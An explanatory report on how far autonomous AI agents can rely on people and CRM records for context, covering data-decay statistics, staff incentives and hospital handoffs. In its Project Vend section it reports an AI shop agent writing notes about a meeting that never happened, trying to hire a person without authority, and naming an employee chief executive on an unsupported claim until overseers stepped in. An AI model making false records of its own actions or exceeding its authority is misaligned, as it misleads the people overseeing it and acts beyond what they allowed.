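# How reliable are people as a source of context for autonomous AI agents?

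## What do autonomous agents need people to tell them?

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and takes many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the agent as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs input from a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may not know the cap, and may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.

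The cap is a piece of context, meaning a fact about the situation that the agent needs in order to act correctly. Organisations keep much of their context in systems of record, the databases they treat as authoritative. The system of record for customers is usually customer relationship management (CRM) software such as Salesforce, which stores contacts, deals and interactions. The language model at the core of an agent does not contain these records, so it requests them through tools, which are functions that query the CRM. A surrounding program runs each query and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve agents a simulated company to read in this way, including customer records, support tickets, call transcripts and chat messages. The agents could not reach any information that those systems did not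 hold.

Suppose a software firm uses an agent to renew its customers' contracts, working from a CRM of 10,000 contacts. Some weeks before a contract ends, the agent looks up the contact's name and the current price and sends an offer. One contact has left her firm, but the CRM still lists her. The account manager promised another customer a discount over the phone and never wrote it down. Even though the agent uses the CRM correctly, it will send one offer to someone who can no longer sign it and the other without the discount, which the customer will see as a broken promise.

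### Four things people do for an agent

Payments, logins and support tickets create their own records. A departure happens inside another company, and a spoken promise exists only in the memories of the people on the call until one of them writes it down. Much of a firm's working practice is similar. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, a 2026 paper of that title, points out that general-purpose models come with no knowledge of a company's policies, role structures or ways of handling exceptions, and that these differ between departments and even between teams. (An exception is a case in which staff should not follow the usual rule or record.)

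People supply this kind of context through four tasks:

- Keeping records current. Somebody replaces the departed contact's name in the CRM.
- Handing over cases. When the account manager passes a customer to the agent, along with responsibility for the renewal, what the manager knows about that customer has to go too.
- Reporting exceptions. Somebody flags that the standard price does not apply to this customer.
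- Answering when the agent asks.

The last of these works differently, because the agent starts the exchange. Staff no longer have to remember to volunteer information, but this only helps with gaps the agent has detected. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million completed turns and half a million human interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Of the times Claude stopped, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. So even with an agent that asks questions, people often had to volunteer something it had not asked about. Claude itself classified the stops and interruptions, and the users were mostly software engineers following the work as it happened,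 whereas nobody is watching an agent that sends renewals overnight.

Asking people can work well when they cooperate. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes a simulation in which an agent questioned employees across a company network to reconstruct undocumented descriptions of database tables. The agent reached a recall of 94.9% and often succeeded without contacting the employee who originally had the knowledge. Because the employees were also simulated, the result does not show whether busy staff would reply.

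### From an event to an action

Between a change in the world and a correct action by the agent lie several steps, and each can fail separately.

| Step | A failure in the renewal example | What the agent finds in the CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Something changes | Nothing has changed, but somebody enters a change anyway | A new entry that is false |
| A person notices | Nobody at the firm hears that the contact has left | The old entry |
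| The person judges it worth recording | The account manager regards the discount as a private understanding | The old entry |
| The person records it | The manager means to enter it and forgets, or puts it in a private spreadsheet | The old entry |
| The agent retrieves it | The promise is in a call transcript, and the agent opens only the contract | The old entry, with the truth stored elsewhere |
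| The agent uses it | The agent reads a note about the discount and quotes the full price | The correct entry |

The chance that a real change ends in the right action is the product of the chances of success at the five later steps, each taken given that the earlier ones succeeded. As an illustration, if each step worked nine times in ten, about 59% of changes would end in the right action. A workforce that is fairly diligent at every step can therefore still leave an agent badly informed.

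*Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts*, a review of 40 studies, describes clinical teams who passed on facts about patients' social circumstances by word of mouth and recorded them late or never, perhaps because they considered them too subjective for the record. Account managers plausibly misjudge or fail to record informal promises in the same way, though nothing in the review tests this. The review also covers a study in which a search by diagnostic code would have missed 110 of 119 mental health diagnoses, even though other parts of the record held the information needed to make them. This finding applies more directly to agents, since an agent that queries only the coded fields would miss the same cases. An agent can read free text far faster than a clinician can, if something leads it to look there.

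Sometimes a record exists but nobody has updated it. Amazon said in March 2026 that one of several recent outages on its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denies that AI caused the outages, but Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until somebody deleted the reference. In the wiki case, a person took the action, but that did not stop the error.

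Gruenbaum and colleagues tested the retrieval step with questions that almost exactly match the two gaps in the renewal example. In one, the contract record shows a service credit of 0, but on a recorded call the salesperson promises five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. An agent has to find this promise and count the months from the support tickets to reach the correct answer of 15%. The twelve agents did so in 10 of 36 runs. In another question, somebody mentions on a call that a contact has left the customer's firm, and the agents answered correctly in 21 of 36 runs. The strongest pairing of model and software, built on Claude Fable 5.1, got all twelve of its runs right on the four questions that depended on a spoken remark.

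So the best agents of September 2026 could often recover a promise from a transcript. But the test is easier than the renewal case in two ways. Its questions contain clues that something is wrong, such as asking what credit the customer is *actually* due or which contact is no longer there. An instruction to renew a contract has no such clues. The evidence in the test also always exists somewhere in the company's systems, whereas an agent can't find a promise that nobody recorded. Gruenbaum and colleagues also report how agents did without a pointer to the right record, on two questions where several records looked alike and only dates or small marks distinguished the right one. Across all the agents, one of 72 runs succeeded. The four strongest agents searched less on these questions than on any other, and never declined to answer. The whole test uses one generated company, built by the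 vendor that employs the researchers, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the pattern.

### Why a missing update looks like no change

In four of the table's six rows, the agent finds the old entry, which is also what it would find if nothing had happened. Epidemiologists who work from patient records know this problem, which Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, calls hidden missingness. Records rarely note that a doctor looked for a disease and did not find it, so a blank can mean either "no disease" or "nobody checked". Williams separates a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which rests on little. The ambiguity is in the records themselves, so it affects an agent as much as an epidemiologist.

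Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 contacts change jobs and staff record half of the moves. That leaves 9,000 unedited entries, of which 1,000, or one in nine, are wrong. If a share *d* of entries should change and staff record a share *r* of those changes, the stale share of the unedited entries is *d*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *dr*). The agent can calculate *dr* by counting the edits, but it cannot work out *d* or *r* from that alone. If it counts 1,000 edits, 1,000 people could have moved and staff recorded every move, leaving no stale entries, or 5,000 could have moved and staff recorded a fifth of the moves, leaving 44% of the unedited entries wrong. These numbers are invented, but the agent faces the same ambiguity whatever the true rate of data decay, the process by which correct records become wrong as the world changes.

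A blank is also weaker evidence that there was nothing to record when a file has few entries. In the diabetes study that Williams uses as an example, patients had between 2 and 1,437 encounters from which to establish their starting condition, and a condition is more likely to go undocumented when there are few encounters. The CRM equivalent would be a customer who signs once a year and otherwise never calls. Although that customer's entry looks as clean as any other, it has had the fewest chances of being corrected.

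People make this mistake too. One study in the mental health review found that clinicians who see no note about a patient failing to follow treatment may assume that the patient is following it. A colleague can sometimes correct them in conversation. An agent can get the same help only if someone has built it a way to ask and something prompts it to doubt the record.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was told in its instructions that it was a digital agent, and that people at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner and an AI safety evaluation company, could restock or inspect the shop's machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free.

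Claudius therefore relied on people for its information about what was on the shelves. At a later installation in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, buyers tapped their item on a touch screen, and Claudius used those taps to track inventory, according to a Journal report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. If somebody took a snack without tapping, it would stay in the count.

The first phase lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a novelty that staff had started ordering, without doing any research, and sold them below cost. It also didn't always act on what people told it. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. Its own notes weren't a reliable record either, since they once described a meeting with Anthropic's security team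 that never happened. Companies may not be watching for these problems. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* and concluded that no role owns agents' context and memory, so nobody manages their freshness or provenance (the record of where information came from, who entered it and when somebody last checked it). Only three of the 16 discussed agent memory in depth.

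After the first phase, Anthropic suggested that a CRM might help, and it supplied one in the second. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. An agent that can see its costs can more easily avoid selling below them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase.

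The improvement is good evidence for the changes as a whole but weak evidence for any one of them, so it is impossible to say how much the CRM contributed. Anthropic also moved to newer models, rewrote the instructions, gave Claudius a web browser, and added a second agent as "CEO" and a third to make merchandise. It also forced Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which it counts among the most effective changes. Meanwhile, customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

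Claudius still relied on staff to deliver goods and stack shelves, and it had to go through a person to make a purchase. It relied on staff for information, too. It learned of possible shoplifting only because an employee reported it. When it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, a colleague had to point out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.

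In the closest call, a product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, saw no problem, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. Then another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. The law is public and no database entry was stale, but the agents had no reason to look the law up. They were lucky that a colleague knew this obscure statute and stepped in.

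In the remaining episode, by contrast, Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, the employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

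Anthropic's staff were testing the agent for fun, and its models have advanced a good deal since. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that AI was "zero years away" from being able to take over a vending business completely, although an agent still "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests at once. A more capable model would probably have asked for a tally of the votes. The renewal agent's problem is harder because there is no tally to ask for. If the customer with the unwritten discount replies that the account manager promised 15% off, that message looks the same as one from a customer who is making it up. The agent can find out only by asking the account manager, who has to remember the call and reply.

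## How quickly do customer records go wrong, and why do staff not correct them?

Firms that sell business contact data usually claim that 22.5% to 30% of customer records go wrong each year, and some claim 70%. The evidence for these figures is poor. One check of real records, together with official statistics on job changes, suggests that roughly 15% to 27% of business contacts leave their job or become unreachable in a year. The renewal example assumed one in five, which falls within that range. But the range covers only facts about people and their employers, not deal status or spoken promises. For those, the main question is why staff leave a record wrong or blank when they know the correct information.

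### Where the 22.5% and 30% figures come from

The 22.5% figure appears in *Database Decay Simulation*, a web page by HubSpot, which makes marketing software. It refers to email marketing databases, and HubSpot attributes the loss to people changing employer, abandoning old addresses and opting out of emails. Someone who unsubscribes has usually not changed jobs or addresses, so their CRM entry is still correct. The figure therefore measures how fast a mailing list shrinks. Further down the page, HubSpot asks visitors for their number of contacts and web traffic, and offers a sales demonstration.

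Other sellers present this as a fact about business data in general. Cognism's *Data Decay & Degradation* credits HubSpot with the claim that 22.5% of "your B2B data" (business-to-business data) goes bad yearly. DQ Global's *The Longer You Delay, the More the Data Decay* calls the HubSpot page a study that found the rate by simulation. Airscale traces the number to MarketingSherpa, a publisher of marketing research, and says HubSpot's simulation tool validated it. The tool can't have validated it, because no one could estimate a decay rate from what visitors type into the form.

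DemandScience also credits MarketingSherpa for a rate of 2.1% a month. But Paraschiv (2026), in *B2B Data Decay*, gives the same 2.1% and 22.5% and credits Dun & Bradstreet, a large supplier of company data. Vendors therefore attribute one number to three organizations. MarketingSherpa seems the most likely origin, since the vendors who trace the number back furthest end there.

The history of the 30% figure is vaguer. Verum (2026) credits it to multiple industry sources. BounceProof, in *CRM Data Decay*, credits MarketingSherpa with a range of 22% to 30%, after opening with a Dun & Bradstreet estimate that 70% of business data goes out of date within a year. BounceProof then works out what 70% would mean for a database of 50,000 contacts and arrives at 15,000, which is 30%. (The right answer is 35,000.)

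*Keep It Clean*, an older trade article in Chief Marketer, attributes another set of numbers to Dun & Bradstreet. It reports that 20.7% of business postal addresses change in a year, along with about 18% of phone numbers and 12% of company names. These rates at least refer to particular fields, but they are hard to reconcile with a 70% rate from the same company unless the 70% counts any change to any field.

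Nearly all of these pages belong to companies that sell data or tools for cleaning it, and a high rate of decay helps them sell. The pages are therefore very weak evidence of how quickly records go wrong, although 22.5% turns out to be a fairly reasonable guess.

### The business cards behind the 70% figure

The 70% figure comes from a survey. Coe (2020), in *B2B Data Decay*, describes asking audiences at marketing seminars to mark anything on their business cards that had changed in the previous twelve months. Of 1,025 people, 70.8% had at least one change. Biznology (2015) gives 70.3% from over 1,200 cards in a 2009 update of a 2002 study, probably another round of the same survey. LeadGenius' *Stop Losing Revenue to Dirty Data* (2025) credits the 70.3% to the research firm Gartner.

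The 70.8% includes anyone with a change to any item on the card, even just a new job title. Only 29.6% of the people had changed company. The other 41.2% had stayed at the same company but had a new title, new responsibilities, a new address or a new company name. For the renewal agent, a changed title often doesn't matter, since its offer still reaches the right person. The respondents were people who attend marketing seminars, and there's no particular reason to think a typical firm's customers change jobs as often. When Coe put the question to other audiences, 70% of about 100 people in London reported a change, but only 45% of 50 people in Shanghai did.

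Biznology also converts its yearly figure of 70.3% into a monthly rate of just over 5%, but the two don't match. If a share *r* of the entries that are still correct goes wrong each month, the share still correct after a year is (1 − *r*)^12. At 5% a month, that is about 0.54, so 46% of entries go wrong in a year. Reaching 70.3% would take nearly 10% a month. Somebody probably divided the yearly figure by twelve, which ignores that an entry can only go wrong once. The vendors' other two figures, 2.1% a month and 22.5% a year, do match, because 0.979^12 is about 0.775.

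### The Radius check of 2016

The most useful figures come from Radius, a company that sold business data to marketers. Nanji's *How Quickly Does B2B CRM Contact Data Become Outdated?* reports that, between May and August 2016, Radius took the CRM entries for 10,000 business contacts and re-examined them three months later, using web research and phone calls. It found that 757 entries were no longer valid, meaning that the person had changed jobs or could no longer be reached. It also found 418 changed phone numbers and 252 email addresses no longer in use.

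A loss of 7.57% a quarter compounds to about 27% a year, because 0.9243^4 is about 0.73. Multiplying the quarterly rate by four instead gives 30%. With 10,000 contacts, chance would move the yearly figure by only about two percentage points in either direction.

The study's design is a bigger worry than its sample size. If some entries were already wrong in May, Radius counted old errors as new ones that quarter. The result also depends on the choice of contacts, since a list full of start-ups will go out of date faster than a list of government offices. And Radius had the same commercial interest in a high number as the other vendors. Still, the figure comes from checking actual CRM entries against the facts, which makes it much stronger evidence than the HubSpot page.

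Anyone who relies on bounced emails to detect departures will probably miss many of them. In the same counts, at most 252 of the 757 invalid contacts can have had a dead email address (assuming one address each), so at least 505, or two-thirds, still had a working one. A likely reason, according to BounceProof, is that employers typically keep a leaver's mailbox open for 30 to 90 days. An agent that emails an offer to a departed contact during that time will get no error message, so it can't tell whether the contact has left or just hasn't replied yet.

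### What official job statistics add

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has nothing to sell, found that 20.6% of US wage and salary workers in January 2026 had been with their employer for a year or less, down from 22.2% two years earlier (EconoTimes, *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026*, 2026). This counts people who joined new employers, whereas a CRM owner cares about people who left old ones, but the two numbers should be similar unless employment is growing or shrinking fast.

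The 20.6% is probably too high for business contacts, because it includes young people in their first jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024), 28.1% of workers aged 25 to 34 had been with their employer for a year or less, compared with 17.5% at 35 to 44 and 12.6% at 45 to 54. People with the authority to sign contracts tend to be in the older groups. Many are also managers, whose median tenure was 5.7 years in 2024, compared with 3.9 for all workers, according to Gomes (2026) in *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*.

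So perhaps 13% to 18% of the people in a typical CRM change employer in a year, which is between half and two-thirds of Radius's 27%. Some of the gap exists because the tenure statistics leave out people who retire and people who take another role at the same company and stop handling the contract. Radius would have counted both as invalid. The rest may come from entries that were already wrong when the check began. The 15% to 27% range above comes from adding a couple of points to the bottom of the official range for retirements and internal moves, and using Radius's figure as the ceiling. In a database of 10,000 contacts, that is 1,500 to 2,700 people a year.

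Another official series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), puts total separations, which include quits, layoffs and retirements, at an average of 3.3% of employment a month in 2025. Compounding that rate gives a higher figure, 33% a year, but wrongly assumes that every worker is equally likely to leave in any given month. Some jobs are refilled several times a year, while 27.5% of workers aged 55 to 64 had been with the same employer for twenty years or more in 2024. Industries also differ, with monthly rates in January 2026 of 6.1% in accommodation and food services and 1.9% in finance and insurance.

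The same problem affects estimates for a CRM. Suppose half of a firm's contacts never leave and the other half leave at 15.14% a quarter, which averages to Radius's 7.57%. After one year, 24% of the contacts have gone, compared with the 27% that a uniform rate predicts. After three years, 43% have gone, compared with a predicted 61%. A rate measured over three months therefore predicts losses fairly well for the next year but poorly for the next three, because the people most likely to leave do so early. It also doesn't show which entries are most likely to go out of date.

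Even if contacts go stale at a steady rate, the chance that an entry is wrong depends on when it was last checked. If a firm verified every contact each January and 27% went stale by the next, an average of 14% of its entries would be stale over the year. The renewal agent sends its offer when the customer's entry is almost a year old, so if nobody has confirmed the contact since the customer signed, the chance that it is stale is close to 27%.

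### Why the rate differs from field to field

Sources give different figures for the same field, partly because they measure different things. The last column of the table shows the ranges that Paraschiv claims.

| Item | Seminar cards: changed in 12 months | Radius check: compounded to a year | Vendor's claim: per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact as a whole | 70.8% (any change) | 27% (moved or unreachable) | 22.5% |
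| Job title or function | 65.8% | – | 15–25% |
| Company | 34.2% | – | 10–15% |
| Phone number | 42.9% | 16% | 15–20% (direct line) |
| Email address | 37.3% | 10% | 20–30% |
| Person's name | 3.8% | – | 1–2% |

Different events make different fields in a customer record wrong. A promotion usually changes only the title. A move to another employer changes the title, company, work phone and work email, though the person may keep the same mobile number. When one company buys another, it may replace every email address at the acquired firm, even if nobody leaves. Names change mostly through marriage and divorce. Because one event can change several fields, errors tend to occur together, so an agent that finds one wrong field in a record, such as the company, has good reason to doubt the others.

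Email is the fastest-changing field in the vendor's column and the slowest of those that Radius checked. Radius counted addresses that had gone out of use. An address can stay in use for months after its owner has left, so a count of addresses that no longer reach the right person would be higher. The vendor's column is also inconsistent. Paraschiv writes that 15% to 20% of professionals change jobs each year and that each change makes the company field wrong, but gives that field a decay rate of 10% to 15%.

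An agent needs the error rate for the specific fields that an action depends on. An offer sent by email depends on the address being correct and on the recipient still being there and still having authority to sign. If a renewal needs two signatories, and each independently has a 27% chance of having moved, the chance that both entries are right is 53%.

An outsider can check every item in the table by searching the web or phoning the company, as Radius did. Deal status is harder to check because only the customer, and perhaps the salesperson, knows whether the customer is about to sign. A single phone call can also change it, so a yearly rate for job changes can't be used to estimate how quickly deal status goes out of date.

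These figures apply even less to spoken promises. Data decay affects entries that were correct when somebody made them, but nobody recorded the promised discount in the renewal example. A database with no decay could still be missing every promise the firm's staff had made.

### Why staff leave errors standing

In the 1980s, companies were spending heavily on software for groups to use together, and much of it failed. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work), Grudin (1988) argued that such software tends to fail when it needs extra work from people who get no direct benefit from it. This explanation fits CRM well.

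The paper's opening example is automatic meeting scheduling. A manager lists the people who should attend, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. This saves the manager effort, but it only works if the subordinates maintain electronic calendars they would not otherwise keep, and few of them do. The program treats the blank calendars as free time and books meetings that clash with other commitments. An agent makes the same mistake when it treats an unedited CRM entry as a sign that nothing has happened.

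The account manager in the renewal example is in the same position as the subordinates. A manager who hears that a contact has left gains nothing from entering it in the CRM, because they already know it. The entry would help the colleague who inherits the account, the marketing department, the sales director and now the agent. A single omission also does the manager no visible harm, at least until much later.

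Finding an unnoticed error takes far more time than recording a known one. Suppose each account manager looks after 500 contacts and needs five minutes to check one. A quarterly check would take about 42 hours, or more than three hours a week. At Radius's rate, it would turn up 38 invalid contacts, so each would take over an hour to find, and 92% of the checks would find nothing. The five minutes is a guess, but even at one minute per contact, each error would take 13 minutes to find. Given how firms pay salespeople, it makes sense for them to spend that time selling.

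Staff do write things down when the notes are useful to them. A private notebook or spreadsheet takes no more effort than a CRM entry, has room for shorthand, guesses and frank remarks about the customer, and is hidden from colleagues. Grudin expected people to resist decision-support software if it recorded information that a participant wanted to keep within the meeting. An account manager who has offered a discount without permission has a similar reason to keep it out of the CRM. Such information is then written down only in private notes, where no agent will find it.

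According to Grudin, managers who decide which software to develop tend to overlook all this because they judge software by what it would do for people like themselves. Developers of project-management tools were putting their effort into displays for the manager, when the hard part was getting everyone else to enter things that happened "around, rather than through, the system", such as meetings and phone calls. One computer system for running an aircraft carrier, meant mainly to help the commanding officer and department heads, took ten years to develop. The crew eventually replaced it with a system that had no management features, and one reported reason the original failed was that it was hard to get everyone to use it.

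In another case in the paper, staff went beyond neglect and faked their use of a work-management system. After an employee used it to report a priority problem, the system began requesting progress reports, to be forwarded to the chief executive. Staff quickly stopped reporting priority problems. When the system detected that they had stopped using it, it alerted the administrator, who complained. Staff then wrote programs that opened their files from time to time and changed the dates, which was enough to pass the system's check. The company eventually withdrew the system.

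Grudin heard this story from a colleague, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. It does show how a rule that requires up-to-date records can lead people to update only the dates. An agent that reads "last modified: yesterday" can tell that a person or program modified the record yesterday, but not whether anyone checked its contents.

### Can management simply require accurate records?

One could reasonably object that this argument does not apply to CRM. Grudin distinguished cheap applications, which no company will reorganise itself to use, from large systems introduced with senior backing, new job descriptions and training. A modern CRM is much closer to the large system, and firms can and do make data entry part of the job. Grudin notes an encouraging precedent in programming, where many people once regarded documenting their code as an imposition but later accepted it as part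 of their work.

Requiring a field probably does get it filled in, but is less effective at getting an accurate value, because a form can check that a value is present and in the right format but usually cannot check that it is true. BounceProof lists placeholders such as "test@test.com" among the things sales teams type into CRMs. For an agent, a placeholder can be worse than an empty field, because an empty field might prompt a question.

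Grudin's preferred remedy was to make sure that everyone who does the work also benefits directly. Failing that, he suggested cutting the work to a minimum or rewarding people for doing it. Email met the first condition because everyone both sends and receives it. *Groupware and Social Dynamics* later described email and bulletin boards as still among the field's few clear successes. This is consistent with Grudin's argument, although email had other advantages, such as simplicity.

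All of this evidence concerns people using office software decades ago, and none of the systems acted on its records as an agent does. The argument about incentives still applies, but an agent could either strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep records accurate. If it renews contracts on an account manager's behalf, a correct entry saves the manager work, and a wrong one soon produces an embarrassing email to the manager's own customer. That is a more direct reason to keep the CRM accurate than most salespeople have had before. If a central team runs the agent and takes credit for the renewals, the account manager is again doing extra work for someone else's benefit. A firm can therefore partly influence the quality of its records by choosing who benefits from the agent's results.

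### Why salespeople might misstate a deal

Records go out of date when staff neglect them, but sales staff can also have reasons to enter information they know is wrong. A CRM entry for a deal typically includes its stage, value, expected closing date and probability of success. Managers use this information to forecast revenue and to judge the salesperson who entered it.

Salespeople can have reasons to understate or overstate their deals. A salesperson may play a deal down until it is nearly certain to keep good prospects from raising next year's target, to beat the forecast, or to keep the boss out of the negotiation. A salesperson with too few prospects has a reason to keep dead deals open and rate weak ones highly, since honest entries would invite awkward questions now and the bad news can wait until the end of the quarter. How strong these motives are will depend on the firm's pay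 plan and on how its managers react to bad news.

Because the errors go in both directions, they can cancel out in the total. Suppose two salespeople each have ten deals worth $50,000, and every deal has a 40% chance of closing. Their combined expected revenue is $400,000. The cautious salesperson enters 20% for each deal and the worried one enters 60%, so the CRM forecasts $100,000 from one and $300,000 from the other, which gives the correct total even though every entry is wrong. A sales director who only needs the total would conclude that the CRM was reliable. But an agent that decides deal by deal which customers to chase or offer a discount would be using the wrong probability every time. Accurate total forecasts are therefore poor evidence that an agent can rely on the individual entries.

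People may also change what they enter in a field once an agent acts on it. In Grudin's case, staff stopped reporting priority problems once a report set off unwelcome demands. If an agent offered a discount to every customer whose deal had sat at one stage for thirty days, a salesperson who wanted the discount could leave the recorded stage unchanged, and one who wanted the customer left alone could advance it. The field would then record what the salesperson wanted the agent to do. A firm that tested such an agent on last year's records would not see this effect, because staff had no agent to influence when they entered them.

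### Do automatic capture and enrichment solve the problem?

Software can now do much of the data entry. It logs emails and meetings in the CRM and transcribes calls, and enrichment services update contact details from outside sources such as professional networking profiles. If staff don't update records because doing so takes effort and benefits others, removing the effort should help a great deal. This is close to what Grudin recommended.

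The reply is largely right for facts about employment. Job changes often leave public traces, and a service that watches for them doesn't depend on an account manager's goodwill. Paraschiv claims that automatic enrichment cuts the loss of valid contacts by 80% to 90%, and quotes a sales executive whose team's bounce rate fell from 9% to under 2% after it began refreshing its database every quarter. Both numbers come from a seller of the service. A database can also have a low bounce rate and still list many people who have left their jobs, since at least two-thirds of the invalid contacts in the Radius check still had a working address.

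Outside suppliers also have stale data. BounceProof, which promotes email verification, a partly competing product, says these suppliers get their data from data brokers and by scraping websites. It warns that details from six months ago may describe people who have since left their jobs, especially directors and vice-presidents. Coe once bought a list of technology managers from a firm that said it called every contact once a year. More than 60% of the people on the list had left or changed jobs, and the firm turned out not to have been making the calls. Checking records is tedious, and the buyer can't easily see whether anyone has done it, so paying another company to do it doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

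Enrichment can undo a correction. If an account manager replaces a departed contact's name with their successor's on Monday, and a supplier's older file arrives on Friday, the CRM needs a rule for which name to keep. A rule that always keeps the name received last would restore the person who left.

Call transcripts help with a different gap, because they can preserve promises that nobody typed in. When a call is recorded, the main difficulty is finding the promise later, not writing it down. The best agents that Gruenbaum and colleagues tested could already find such promises when a question hinted that there was something to find.

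Automatic capture helps less when something other than effort keeps staff from recording accurate information. It can record that a customer sounded keen, but the salesperson still decides what probability of a sale to enter. It also misses conversations over lunch or on a personal phone, and someone who doesn't want a promise on record can make it there.

Enrichment changes the mix of errors an agent will meet. Suppose that out of every 100 wrong or missing facts in a CRM, 80 concern jobs and contact details and 20 are unrecorded promises or misstated deals. If enrichment fixes 80% of the first group and none of the second, 36 errors remain, and more than half of them involve promises and deals. The database is much more accurate overall, but a larger share of its remaining errors are ones that somebody had a reason to leave there. Neither a web search nor a call to the customer's switchboard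 will find those errors.

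## What gets lost when one person hands work to another?

People sometimes withhold context on purpose, as when an account manager keeps a promised discount out of the CRM, but they also fail to pass it on when they are trying to. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where a doctor who finishes a shift tells the next doctor about the patients. Both want the patients to do well and neither gains by leaving something out, so the incentives that spoil customer records matter much less here.

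In a typical handoff, two doctors go through a list of patients, often with a written summary. When the first doctor leaves, the second becomes responsible for patients they may never have met. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals, defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication", according to PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*.

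Handoffs in hospitals are unusually easy to study. The Joint Commission's *Take 5* estimates that a typical teaching hospital has more than 4,000 a day. They happen at set times, so an observer can sit in, and mistakes often leave traces in medical records. By contrast, a salesperson might hand over an account a few times a year, and if a promise to the customer is forgotten, nobody may ever connect that to the handoff.

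### What interns believed they had passed on

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues measured what gets lost when paediatric interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) at the University of Chicago hand over patients. After a handoff, the researchers asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would report as the important information about each patient, and the reasoning behind it. They then separately asked the incoming intern to list the most important things the outgoing intern had communicated. Both could look at the written handoff notes while they answered.

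UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes how interns handed patients over to each other. In 60% of cases, the outgoing intern wrongly believed they had conveyed the most important piece of information about a patient. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. Even so, both rated their handoffs highly. Conditions were better than in many hospitals, because the interns talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, supervised by more experienced doctors.

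The 60% figure is better read as the share of patients for whom the two doctors came away with different ideas of what mattered most, because an incoming intern who heard and remembered the fact in question but ranked other things above it would also have counted as a failure. That is still a serious problem, because a doctor covering a ward at night has to choose whom to check on first. The study was also small, covering 72 patients at one hospital, so chance alone could move the figure by about 11 percentage points either way. The researchers completed 52 interviews, only 59% of those they could have done.

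Interns communicated tasks and instructions much more reliably than facts. They successfully communicated 65% of to-do items, such as a blood test to check at ten o'clock, and 69% of instructions for what to do if something happened, but 38% of knowledge items, such as a fact about the patient's history.

### Why senders overestimate what listeners understand

Chang and colleagues attribute the problem to egocentric thinking, which here means judging how clear a message is from one's own point of view. Suppose a doctor going off shift says "keep an eye on his breathing". After a night with the patient, the doctor connects the phrase with a bad hour at 3 a.m. and the treatment that ended it, so the message seems clear and the doctor moves on. The listener doesn't know about that hour but can still give the phrase a sensible meaning, such as looking in once or twice, and so has no reason to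 ask a question.

Vineet Arora, one of the researchers, said in Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*, "We use vague language and assume people know what we're talking about." Her co-author Boaz Keysar, a psychologist, told UChicago Medicine that the same gap between perceived and actual success is common in other settings. He also said that high stakes make miscommunication worse, even though one would expect people to take more care. But the interns' study can't support that second claim because it had no low-stakes comparison group.

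Speakers often leave out the conclusion they draw from a fact, which would explain why plain knowledge is passed on least reliably. A doctor can check a blood test at ten o'clock without knowing why it matters, but a fact about the patient's history is useful only if the listener draws the same conclusion from it as the speaker did. It is also possible that the incoming interns forgot some items or had good reasons to rank them differently.

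If the mechanism is right, urging people to communicate clearly won't help much, because they believe they already do. They need evidence of what the listener has understood. An account manager who hands over a customer with the note "go easy on price" knows it means a promised 15% discount. Rereading the note won't show the manager that the discount is missing, because the manager will remember it each time.

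### The five elements of I-PASS

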